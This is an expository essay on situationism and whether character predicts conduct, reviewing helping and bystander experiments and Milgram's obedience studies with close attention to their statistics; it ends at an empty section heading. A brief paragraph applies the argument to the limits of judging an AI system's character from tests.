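# Situationism and whether good character predicts conduct in new situations

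## What situationists deny and defenders of character affirm

Situationism is the view that features of the situation explain and predict behaviour better than broad character traits do. It developed from psychological studies that followed the same people from one setting to another. In the late 1990s a few philosophers used it to challenge an old idea in ethics, that a good person has virtues such as honesty and courage and acts on them in every situation that calls for them.

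Situationists and defenders of character disagree about an inference that almost everyone makes, from a person's good conduct in one situation to good conduct in a different one. Suppose a new bookkeeper reports an overpayment nobody else had spotted. The shop owner concludes that she is honest, and a month later gives her the keys to the safe. The owner is assuming that a lasting disposition produced the good act, and that the same disposition will keep her honest with the safe, where the sums are bigger and nobody is checking. Defenders of character think both assumptions can be true of a person, and that a good upbringing helps make them true. Situationists accept much of the first assumption but reject most of the second.

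### Aristotle's picture of virtue

A character trait is a lasting disposition to notice, feel, reason and act in a certain way, for which others can praise or blame the person who has it. Personality is broader and also includes gregariousness and musical taste. The distinction between the two can depend on wording. Badhwar (2013) points out in *Moral Character* that "gives of his wealth freely" describes a neutral personality trait, while "is generous with his wealth" describes the same habit as a character trait. A virtue is a morally good character trait, which leads a person to act well for the right reasons.

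The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* illustrates the idea of a disposition with a sugar cube, which is soluble even when dry because it would dissolve in water. A trait likewise covers what someone would do in situations that may never arise, so calling a person honest is always a claim about more than her past conduct. One lie does not refute that claim, but someone who regularly lies to parents and teachers does not have the virtue of honesty, however long she has told her friends the truth.

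Most defenders of character still start from Aristotle's account, in which practice and early training form settled dispositions to deliberate, feel and choose well. Feeling matters as much as action, so a courageous person feels as much fear as the danger warrants and acts accordingly. Full virtue also requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and deliberate well about it. Badhwar ties this ability directly to new situations, arguing that no set of rules can list the right response to every circumstance in advance, so a virtuous person has to understand the reasons behind good conduct and apply them afresh.

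Aristotle held that virtuous action comes from a "firm and unchangeable character" and that a good person will never do what is hateful and mean, even in misfortune. He thought that the most terrifying dangers reveal who is brave better than ordinary ones do. He also distinguished the virtuous person from the strong-willed one, who does the same good acts despite appetites that pull the other way. This distinction makes it hard to judge character from conduct. A strong-willed bookkeeper keeps the same honest accounts as a virtuous one as long as her will holds, so an employer may learn which of them he hired only when she faces a stronger temptation than any she has faced on the job.

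### Stability and consistency

The philosopher John Doris, who did much to bring situationism into ethics, described this tradition's commitments in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002). In his account, a global trait has both stability and consistency. *Stability* means behaving similarly when the same kind of situation recurs. *Consistency*, or cross-situational consistency, means acting in keeping with the trait across different kinds of situation, including those that make it hard to do so.

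The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses temperance to illustrate the difference between stability and consistency. A woman who eats moderately in restaurants, month after month, shows stability. To have temperance as a global trait, she must also eat moderately at home, in airports, alone and with friends, and show the same restraint with drink and sex. If she always eats moderately in restaurants but gets very drunk at weekends, her conduct is stable but not consistent.

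Doris's test is that a person with a trait will behave accordingly, in situations that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance, though not necessarily every time. He admits that "markedly" is vague and that the standard varies by trait. Loyalty may require near-unfailing performance, compassion may require acting on only a fair share of the opportunities, and a few failures may be enough to make someone a coward. Friendliness at a party where everyone is friendly reveals little about any one guest, so Doris also requires at least some of the situations to be "diagnostic", meaning unfavourable enough that the person's own disposition is the better explanation of the good behaviour.

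Situationists accept that people have some stable dispositions. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) allows for local traits, which are dispositions confined to one kind of situation that may be very narrow. Someone might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a coin in a phone booth, and just as reliably walk past when the coin slot was empty. Doris denies that such traits add up to compassion. He also rejects the Aristotelian idea that good traits tend to occur together, so that a generous person is more likely than others to be compassionate.

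Situationists still have to explain why most people seem fairly predictable to those who know them. Doris answers that most people live within a structured and limited range of situations. A clerk who has been honest for twenty years may have spent all twenty at the same desk, under the same supervisor, with the same small opportunities to steal. Either a firm disposition or the unchanging situation would produce that record, and the two explanations lead to different predictions only when the clerk's situation changes.

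Situationists can accept that people differ and that situations don't determine everything, though critics have sometimes attributed the opposite views to them. *Character and Consistency* accepts large individual differences and treats behaviour as the joint product of person and circumstances. The position also allows for a few people of real virtue, because it is a claim about what most people are like.

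### How the dispute arose

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of schoolchildren for honesty and found much less consistency than they had expected, even across rather similar situations. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* and called the idea of traits as broad dispositions "untenable". A bitter quarrel between social and personality psychologists followed. Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had misunderstood him to be saying that people show no consistencies at all. By the 1980s many psychologists had abandoned situationism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that very few would now accept its original claims. Philosophers joined the debate later, with Doris's article in 1998 and Gilbert Harman's *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* in 1999. The abstract of Harman's paper, as given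 on PhilArchive, reports "no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense". His *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009) made the milder claim that social psychology does not demonstrate that there are no such traits, but should shake anyone's confidence that they obviously exist.

### What a correlation measures

Much of the psychological evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures are related across people. At 1, a person's score on one measure can be predicted exactly from her score on the other, and high scores go with high scores. At 0, the measures have no straight-line relationship. At -1, prediction is again exact, but high scores on one measure go with low scores on the other.

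Suppose a teacher gives each of five pupils five chances to cheat in exams and five chances to keep money that is not theirs, and counts how often each pupil behaves honestly.

| Pupil | Honest in exams | Honest with money |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 |
| David | 4 | 2 |
| Eva | 5 | 4 |

The average in each column is 3. To find *r*, we multiply each pupil's distance from the average in one column by their distance in the other. Anna's distances are -2 and 0, which gives 0; Ben's are -1 and -2, which gives 2. Carla, David and Eva add 0, -1 and 2, so the sum is 3. Dividing this by 10, the largest sum these two sets of scores could have produced, gives *r* = .30, close to the figure that Mischel treated as the usual ceiling when traits predict single acts.

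A correlation of .30 has modest practical value. If we predicted that, of any two pupils, the one more honest in exams would also be more honest with money, we would be right about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

A correlation also doesn't show changes that affect everyone equally, because it only compares people with one another. If a new temptation made every pupil dishonest on one more occasion, their order and *r* would stay the same even though the amount of dishonesty rose. Past conduct can therefore be a good guide to who will behave better than whom but a poor guide to how well anyone will behave, which is what the shop owner handing over the keys needs to know.

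### Whether observers overrate character

Situationists say broad traits are rare, yet nearly everyone believes in them. Harman explains this belief by the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook what the situation contributed. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) traces the idea of this error to the 1930s and 1940s, but a 1967 experiment, whose result surprised the two men who ran it, set off decades of research.

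Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students an essay for or against Fidel Castro and asked them to estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (hostile) to 70 (favourable). Carleton College's teaching summary, *Jones & Harris (1967)*, gives the averages. When readers believed the writer had chosen the side, they put the pro-Castro writer at 59.6 and the anti-Castro writer at 17.4. When they believed an instructor had assigned the side, the estimates were 44.1 and 22.9, so half of the gap remained even though the essay should have revealed little about the writer's opinion.

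The effect is well supported. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) tested it with 7,197 participants, who read essays on the death penalty. On a scale from 1 to 15, readers rated the writer's own support for the death penalty at 10.98 when the writer had been assigned to defend it and at 4.45 when assigned to oppose it. Other experiments show the same pattern in judgments of ability. In *Getting to know you*, Westra describes a quiz game in which chance decided who wrote the hard questions and who answered them, yet onlookers rated the questioners as more intelligent.

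It is less clear whether readers of the essays are making a mistake. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that the charge rests on a false standard, since it treats the situation as completely forcing the behaviour, which real situations seldom do. In one study, fewer than 70 per cent of students wrote the essay the experimenter had asked for, so a finished essay is some evidence about its writer.

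Their own example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while a guard looks on. They give the person's disposition a strength *d* and the situation a strength *s*, and relate both to the probability *a* of donating:

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

Suppose half of all visitors are generous (*d* = 1) and half are not (*d* = −1). With nobody watching (*s* = 0), 73 per cent of the generous visitors donate and 27 per cent of the others do, so a donation raises the chance that a visitor is generous from 50 to 73 per cent. With the guard watching (*s* = 1.5), the rates are 92 and 62 per cent, so a donation is weaker evidence of generosity and raises the chance only to 60 per cent.

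This shows that some inference from constrained behaviour to character is reasonable, but not that people infer the right amount. An observer who underrates the guard's influence can reason correctly from that estimate and still be too confident about the visitor's character. Harman accuses people of underrating situations in this way.

The argument from error has a second gap. Westra separates the claim that broad traits are rare from the claim that people are bad at judging them, since people could misjudge traits that are real. He also thinks observers are better than the experiments suggest, because participants had to judge strangers from one essay or one photograph. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, similarly doubts that the laboratory effects are pervasive in everyday judgements of people. The shop owner, with a single overpayment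 to go on, is about as badly placed as the students reading essays. A colleague of ten years knows far more, although she too may have seen the bookkeeper only at the office.

### Three kinds of prediction

"Does character predict conduct?" combines questions that have different answers. The easiest is whether someone will act the same way when the same situation recurs, such as whether the bookkeeper will report the next overpayment. Situationists and their opponents agree that her past conduct is a good guide here, since the prediction requires only stability.

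A person's conduct is harder to predict in a situation that is new to her but familiar to others, such as holding the keys to a safe. Situationists and defenders of character disagree about how consistent people are between familiar situations and ones like this. Psychologists can measure that consistency by observing the same people in both settings and computing a correlation. Those who don't rely on her character can still draw on how other people have acted when they held the keys to a safe, since Doris advises that it is often safest to expect a person to do what most people do in that situation.

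Some situations are unlike any in which a person has been observed, such as holding great power for the first time. People ordinarily mean their descriptions of someone's character to cover these situations too. In Doris's example, nobody has seen Jim on a sinking ship, but those who call him courageous mean, among other things, that he would do his duty on one. Aristotle's defenders have a reason to think character predicts conduct in new situations, since practical wisdom is an ability to handle what is new. But a correlation between two familiar settings does not test this directly, and predicting from what most people do also becomes less reliable. Earlier holders of an office provide some record of how power affects people, though they may have differed from the newcomer in ways that helped them get the office. For a kind of power that nobody has ever held, there is no such record.

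Developers of AI systems try to give them a good character, and they judge the result by how the systems behave in tests and everyday use. If such a system came to hold power that no one had held before, trusting it on that basis would mean predicting its conduct in a new situation, with no earlier holder to compare it with.

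## How small changes in a situation alter whether people help

Situationists take much of their evidence from experiments on helping. Researchers stage a small accident or an emergency, change one feature of the surroundings, and count how many people help. Harman and Doris built their case around compassion, which suited the evidence because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists have studied helping much more than other moral behaviour. The features varied include a coin in a telephone, the noise of a lawnmower and a stranger who stays in his seat. Few people would give any of these as a reason for helping or refusing to help.

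Each participant usually faced the situation only once, so researchers did not observe the same person in both conditions. The results are still evidence about consistency when people are assigned to conditions at random. Suppose 60 per cent help in one condition and 20 per cent in the other. If the two groups are otherwise alike, at least 40 per cent of people would help in the first condition but not in the second, and anyone who saw them help in the first and expected them to help in the second would be wrong. This inference is more reliable when the gap is larger and more people are tested.

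### A dime in a telephone booth

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones in shopping malls and left others empty. As each caller came out of the booth, a woman working for the researchers dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the callers who had found a dime, 88 per cent helped her pick up the papers, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. Isen and Levin attributed the difference to mood, arguing that a bit of luck makes people feel good and therefore readier to help.

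These percentages come from 41 people. Fourteen of the 16 who found a dime helped, compared with one of the 25 who found none. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide, but 4 per cent looks oddly low for the group without a dime. In the field study *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers* (2020), about 43 per cent of people walking alone helped a stranger who had dropped something.

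Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. Blevins and Murphy repeated the telephone-booth experiment in 1974 and found no effect. Levin and Isen (1975), in *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, reported that finding a dime also made callers more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have lost. Weyant and Clark (1976), in *Dimes and Helping*, tried the letter version and found no difference. *Feeling Good and Helping* describes two more field studies that also failed to support a link between an unearned reward and helping.

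The idea that mood affects helping has better support than the dime experiment's result. Robert Baron (1997) compared parts of a shopping mall that smelled of baking cookies or roasting coffee with parts that had no such smell. Passers-by near the pleasant smells were more likely to pick up a stranger's dropped pen or give change for a dollar, and they reported better moods. Shoppers had chosen where to walk, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, many other experiments also suggest that mood affects helping, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. A good mood probably does make people somewhat more helpful, but the dime experiment's figures of 88 and 4 per cent are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

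### Hurry and noise

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a wounded man on the road and a Samaritan stops to help. Forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary each read either the parable or a short passage about jobs for seminary graduates, prepared a talk on it, and then walked to the building next door to record the talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

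Before the walk, an assistant told each student that he was early, should go straight over, or was already late. The published percentages and averages imply the following numbers. "Helped" includes indirect help, such as telling someone inside about the man.

| What the student heard | Students | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| There were a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| The other assistant was ready | 22 | 10 (45%) |
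| He was already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Hurry had a statistically significant effect on helping, so chance alone would seldom produce differences this large. The exact rates are much less certain. One of the ten late students helped, which is consistent with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

Darley and Batson's experiment is famous for the conclusion that "Thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping behavior", and for the report that several students on their way to talk about the parable stepped over the man. Yet 53 per cent of the students who had read the parable helped (10 of 19), compared with 29 per cent of those who had read about jobs (6 of 21). The difference was not statistically significant, but a group of 40 is too small for that to mean much. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data,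 runs from a fall in helping of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 50.

If the parable raised helping from 29 to 53 per cent, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in three. Darley and Batson would have needed roughly 130 students for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They acknowledged that the results leaned towards an effect, and the psychologist Anthony Greenwald challenged their "no effect" conclusion in 1975. The study was too small to show whether the parable made no difference or a large one.

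Darley and Batson also measured whether each student treated religion as a means to other things, as an end in itself, or as a search for meaning. None of these predicted who would help. But with 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about .31 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would usually have missed a trait that predicted helping as well as Mischel thought traits typically predict behavior.

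Religious outlook did seem to affect how the 16 helpers behaved. Some refused to leave the man after he said he was fine, and insisted on buying him coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ. Students who treated religion as a search for meaning were less likely to do this. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation controls the instant decision whether to help, and that personality has more influence on the slower choices that follow. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, which came from 16 people and many comparisons.

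Their interviews with the students gave two explanations for the effect of hurry. Almost all the late students later remembered the man as possibly needing help, but some had not realized this as they walked past him. Others had noticed and seemed upset after leaving him. They were torn between stopping for him and helping the experimenter, who was counting on them to arrive. Failing to notice a need and putting another obligation first led to the same behaviour, but the difference matters when judging the students' characters.

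Mathews and Canon (1975), in *Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior*, tested the role of attention more directly. In the laboratory, a man dropped his books and papers in front of another man who was waiting. With only the normal sound of the room, 72 per cent of 18 men helped. With a soft hiss, 67 per cent of 15 helped, and with a loud hiss, 37 per cent of 19 did.

The researchers then moved to a quiet street, where a man unloading a car spilled books from two heavy boxes as another man walked by. The man with the books wore a cast on his whole arm in half the trials. An assistant ran a lawnmower without its muffler in half of the trials with the cast and half of those without it. The researchers tested each of the four combinations on 20 passers-by.

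| | Without a cast | With a cast |
|---|---|---|
| Mower off | 20% helped | 80% helped |
| Mower running | 10% helped | 15% helped |

When the street was quiet, people were much more likely to help a man if he had a cast on his arm. Loud noise nearly eliminated that difference. Mathews and Canon thought that loud noise narrows attention to whatever a person is already doing, so passers-by missed the cast or failed to take in what it meant. A wish to escape the noise might explain the result on the street, but not the one in the laboratory, where the men had to stay in the room whether they helped or not. The experiments could not rule out that noise also put people in a bad mood, and no one asked the passers-by what they had noticed.

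Nobody seems to have repeated the Good Samaritan experiment closely enough to settle its open questions. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a list from an online atlas of replications, has no entry for it. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the list also omits the 1972 dime experiment, which Blevins and Murphy did repeat.

### The effect of other bystanders

In 1969 Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin had students fill in forms while a woman worked in the next room. The students then heard a crash, a scream and cries of pain, as though a bookcase had fallen on her. Of the students who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with one of the 14 (7 per cent) who sat with a stranger who worked for the experimenters and did nothing.

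People are less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. One of several possible causes is that people rely on others' reactions to interpret what they hear. A crash in the next room may or may not be serious, and a calm companion is some evidence that it isn't. If everyone hides their worry while checking how the others react, the whole group can decide that nothing is wrong.

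If this explanation is right, the presence of other people should matter less when the danger is obvious. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, Peter Fischer and his co-workers let participants see a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

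Another possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group can leave it to the others to act, as a lone witness cannot. John Darley and Latané isolated this cause in 1968 by putting students in separate rooms, where they talked over an intercom. One participant, whose voice was in fact a recording, then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The students could not see or hear how the other listeners were reacting, so they could not be misled by others' calm. According to Psych Web's *bystander apathy*, 85 per cent responded when they believed they were the only listener, and 31 per cent when they believed that four others were listening too.

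Fear of embarrassment may also matter. Someone who rushes into the next room and finds a woman picking up books will look foolish, especially in front of a stranger who stayed calm. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005 that people do not realise how strongly this fear affects them. On their account, the passive stranger changes behaviour through a familiar motive, and someone who knew about it could have predicted the result.

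Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) put more weight on differences between people. They argue that other bystanders increase a person's distress, which can lead to avoidance or freezing, and that the strength of this reaction depends on personality. If they are right, the same passive stranger affects some people much more than others, and the average effect hides this variation.

The bystander effect has held up much better than the effect of the dime. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent of people who were alone helped, compared with less than 53 per cent of people in groups. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that helping fell by an average of 0.35 standard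 deviations, equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent of people helping to about 35 per cent. The gap in Latané and Rodin's experiment is about five times as large on the same scale, so the most famous figures greatly overstate how much the presence of others usually reduces helping.

Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker bystander effect in dangerous emergencies, and when the other bystanders were not strangers or had not been told to stay passive. Whether people help also depends on what they have in common with the victim. In a 2005 experiment that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, Mark Levine and his co-workers asked Manchester United supporters to write about their love of the team, then had a jogger fall over near them. The supporters were more likely to help him if he wore a United shirt than if he wore a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. When Levine's team had supporters think of themselves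 as football fans in general, they were as likely to help a jogger in a Liverpool shirt as one in a United shirt, but still less likely to help one in a plain shirt.

Recent studies mostly find the effect, though not for every kind of help. In the 2020 field study, 43 per cent of people walking alone helped with the dropped item, compared with 20 per cent of those walking with someone else. But drivers were no less likely to stop for a pedestrian when they had a passenger. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* (2022) reports fewer replies to an emailed plea for help when the message listed 14 recipients. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people who imagined being the only witness were more likely to say they would call the police or help the victim, but no more likely to say they would confront the harasser or ask others for help.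 That study measured intentions, and the experiments on noise and hurry give some reason to doubt how well people can predict their own behaviour.

### Why somebody usually helps

Latané and Darley began this research after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The press reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping her. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (2007), Manning, Levine and Collins challenge that account but treat the experiments separately, since these do not depend on whether the story is true. The bystander effect also concerns whether a given person helps, rather than whether anyone does, as in the story.

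A low chance that each person helps is compatible with a high chance that somebody does. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the seizure experiment, a lone listener responded 85 per cent of the time. Five real listeners, each with a 31 per cent chance of responding, would give the victim an 84 per cent chance of help, almost the same as with one listener.

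Bystanders influence one another, which can make a victim less likely to get help than if each bystander decided independently. Latané and Rodin found that 70 per cent of students who were alone helped a woman in the next room. They also tested 20 pairs of students who did not know each other. If the students in each pair had decided independently, someone should have helped in 91 per cent of the pairs. Someone helped in only 40 per cent, so the woman was more likely to get help when one student was nearby than when two were.

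In public fights, however, someone usually seems to intervene. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied 219 street-camera recordings of conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Intervening meant trying to calm, block or pull away an aggressor, or consoling or helping a victim. At least one bystander did so in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts. The rate did not differ detectably between the three cities, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10 per cent.

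These recordings do not refute the bystander effect. Philpot and colleagues did not compare groups with lone bystanders, and an average of 16 bystanders were present. If each of 16 people had an independent 14 per cent chance of stepping in, at least one would do so 91 per cent of the time.

The high rate also partly reflects where the cameras were and what the researchers counted. The cameras were in city centres with many bars, and "bystander" meant anyone other than the first two people in the conflict, so it could include their friends. A calming gesture was enough to count as intervening. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who only shouted at the fighters to stop or called the police.

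Someone helped the victim in about nine conflicts out of ten. On average, 3.76 people intervened in each conflict, or about 23 per cent of those present, so an observer who knew nothing else about a particular bystander would be right more often by predicting that they would not intervene. Some of those who did not intervene may have held back because somebody had already stepped in.

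## Why ordinary people obeyed orders to hurt someone

The people who walked past a man in a doorway failed to help him. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether people would hurt someone when ordered to. At Yale University, an experimenter told volunteers to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks, and Milgram recorded when each volunteer stopped. Experts he had asked beforehand expected no more than one or two per cent to continue to the strongest shock, according to Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*. In the best-known version of the experiment, 65 per cent did.

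### A session in Milgram's laboratory

*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes one version of the experiment. A volunteer was paid $4.50 to take part in what he thought was a study of punishment and learning. He met a second man, who was an actor, and a rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair. When the learner mentioned a mild heart condition, the experimenter replied that the shocks were painful but not dangerous.

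The teacher then sat down in the next room at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels under the switches ran from "slight shock" to "danger: severe shock" and finally "XXX". He tested the learner's memory for pairs of words, and for each wrong answer he had to press the next switch up.

No current reached the learner, and his reactions came from a tape. At 150 volts he complained about his heart and demanded to be let out. At 300 volts he refused to answer more questions, and from then on he screamed at each shock. After 345 volts he was silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended when the teacher still refused after the fourth reply, or when he had pressed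 the 450-volt switch three times.

Milgram designed this situation to produce obedience. Russell describes how Milgram adjusted his pilot studies until nearly everyone went to the end, chiefly by putting a solid wall between teacher and learner. He could not usefully compare conditions if nearly everyone obeyed, so he had the learner pound on the wall. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported that 26 of 40 men (65 per cent) went to the highest shock in that version. Another 26 of 40 did so when he added the screams and the heart condition. The 65 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how obedient people are in general, though it is still far above what the experts expected.

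### How obedience changed with the set-up

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 participants and some with 20. The rates below come from his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), except the one for the version with friends and relatives, which he left out of the book. Russell reports that rate from later work in the archives.

| Set-up | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the questions | 92.5% |
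| The learner, a stranger with a heart condition, sat in the next room | 65% |
| The same, in an office in Bridgeport instead of at Yale | 47.5% |
| The participant held the learner's hand on a shock plate | 30% |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 15% |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 10% |
| The participant chose the voltage | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 0% |

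If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of people would go to 450 volts with a stranger in the chair but stop earlier with a friend in it. Knowing that a man had obeyed in one version would have helped little in predicting what he would do in another.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to 450 volts, so most people refused at some point. The paper used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature of the set-up while holding the others constant. Eight of the 14 features examined made a reliable difference to obedience.

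People obeyed more when the experimenter told them to raise the voltage, when he stayed in the room, and when no second experimenter contradicted him. They obeyed less when other teachers refused, when the learner was physically closer, when they knew him personally, and when they had to press the switch themselves. They also obeyed slightly more when a fellow participant gave the orders than when a scientist did, although the scientist was the more legitimate authority. Haslam and colleagues suspect this is a statistical artefact, because the versions with a fellow participant in charge differed in other ways too. The participant's sex, the learner's heart trouble and the move to Bridgeport had no reliable effect.

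Some of these features, unlike a dime in a telephone booth, are good reasons for acting differently. When two scientists disagree about whether to go on, a participant learns something about whether going on is justified. But people also acted differently when a wall hid the victim, although this had no bearing on whether going on was justified.

The experimenter also did not behave the same way throughout, which makes the versions harder to compare. Russell reports, from Gina Perry's work on the tapes, that the experimenter at first ended each session after the fourth reply, as planned. In a late version with women as participants, he told one woman 26 times to continue. The women obeyed at the same rate as the men, 65 per cent, but they had resisted more pressure.

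### The decision at 150 volts

At 150 volts, the learner asked to stop for the first time, crying "Experimenter, get me out of here!" (as quoted in Scientific American). When Dominic Packer reanalysed eight versions of Milgram's experiment in 2008, he found that people who refused were most likely to do so at this point. In the version where the learner mentioned a heart condition, 33 of the 40 men went past 150 volts, and 26 of them continued to the highest shock.

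In a study published in 2009, Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's experiment without its most stressful part. He stopped every session at 150 volts and recorded whether the participant was ready to go on. He also screened out people whom the stress might harm, and told everyone three times that they could leave and keep the money. Even so, 28 of 40 (70 per cent) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version, a gap that chance could easily produce. If those 28 had gone on to the end at the same rate as Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts, about 55 per cent of Burger's whole group would have reached 450 volts, but nobody can check that estimate without running the full procedure.

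Burger also had some participants watch another teacher refuse. About 63 per cent of them were still ready to continue, and FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that the refusal made no reliable difference. Milgram had used two refusing teachers, so one may be too few to reduce obedience.

In Poland, Dariusz Dolinski, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) had half of their participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner his material before testing him. Of these, 31 of 40 pressed all ten switches, compared with 36 of 40 who had only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant, but those who had taught the learner needed more frequent urging from the experimenter, which suggests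 that they were more reluctant.

The high Polish obedience rate in 2025 is not directly comparable with Burger's because Grzyb and Dolinski, to spare participants stress, removed the learner's demand to be released. That demand had made 150 volts a turning point for Milgram's participants.

### Whether participants believed the shocks were real

If participants saw through the deception, they were not obeying an order to hurt anyone. When Milgram later sent his participants a questionnaire, about 80 per cent answered that they had fully or probably believed the shocks were real.

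Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of participants' answers about whether they believed they were causing pain. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed it stopped at a lower average voltage than the others. If belief made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, quotes Perry's estimate that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

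Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why participants would have been so distressed by shocks they knew to be fake. They also count 20 replications from around the world.

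Both sides in the dispute over whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real cite the same questionnaire, and its results partly support each. According to Milgram's book, 47.9 per cent of the obedient and 62.5 per cent of the disobedient said they had fully believed. Including those who "probably" believed, the figures are 74 and 85 per cent. About 44 per cent of those who answered had obeyed, so roughly 38 per cent of the full believers went to 450 volts, compared with 52 per cent of everyone else. If these answers are taken at face value, doubt raised obedience, but more than a third of those who had no doubts still obeyed to the end.

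The true effect of doubt may be even smaller. Participants filled in the questionnaire after learning that the shocks were fake, and anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to remember suspecting it.

Interviews recorded straight after the sessions avoid some of this hindsight. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them. Of the 46 obedient participants, 72 per cent said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. One of them, justifying himself to the experimenter who had just given him the orders, explained, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". He was trusting the experimenter to keep the learner safe, which is different from thinking that there were no shocks.

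Russell argues that even participants who suspected the shocks were fake risked another man's safety by continuing, because the wall kept them from being sure. One participant said he did not believe his friend was being shocked, but he stopped anyway because "I can't take that chance". A stronger suspicion made continuing less reckless, but suspicion alone did not make obedience harmless.

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoided the problem by using real shocks. Two volunteers took turns giving and receiving shocks, which were painful but set at a level each had agreed to. The one giving them could see the other's hand twitch on a screen. Of the roughly 800 people Caspar had tested in earlier studies of this kind, only 27 disobeyed her, 21 of them to spare the other person.

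She then redesigned the experiment to get more refusals, and 108 of 180 volunteers said they had deliberately disobeyed at least some of the time. Small inducements greatly reduced refusals. People refused 43 per cent of the orders when she gave no reason for the shocks, and 20 per cent when she said the shocks served a study of muscle activity. Paying five cents a shock reduced refusals from 45 to 25 per cent. Disbelief cannot explain these results. However, the harm was much milder than in Milgram's story, and 17 of the 70 people who explained why they had obeyed said the pain was bearable.

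### Rival explanations of obedience

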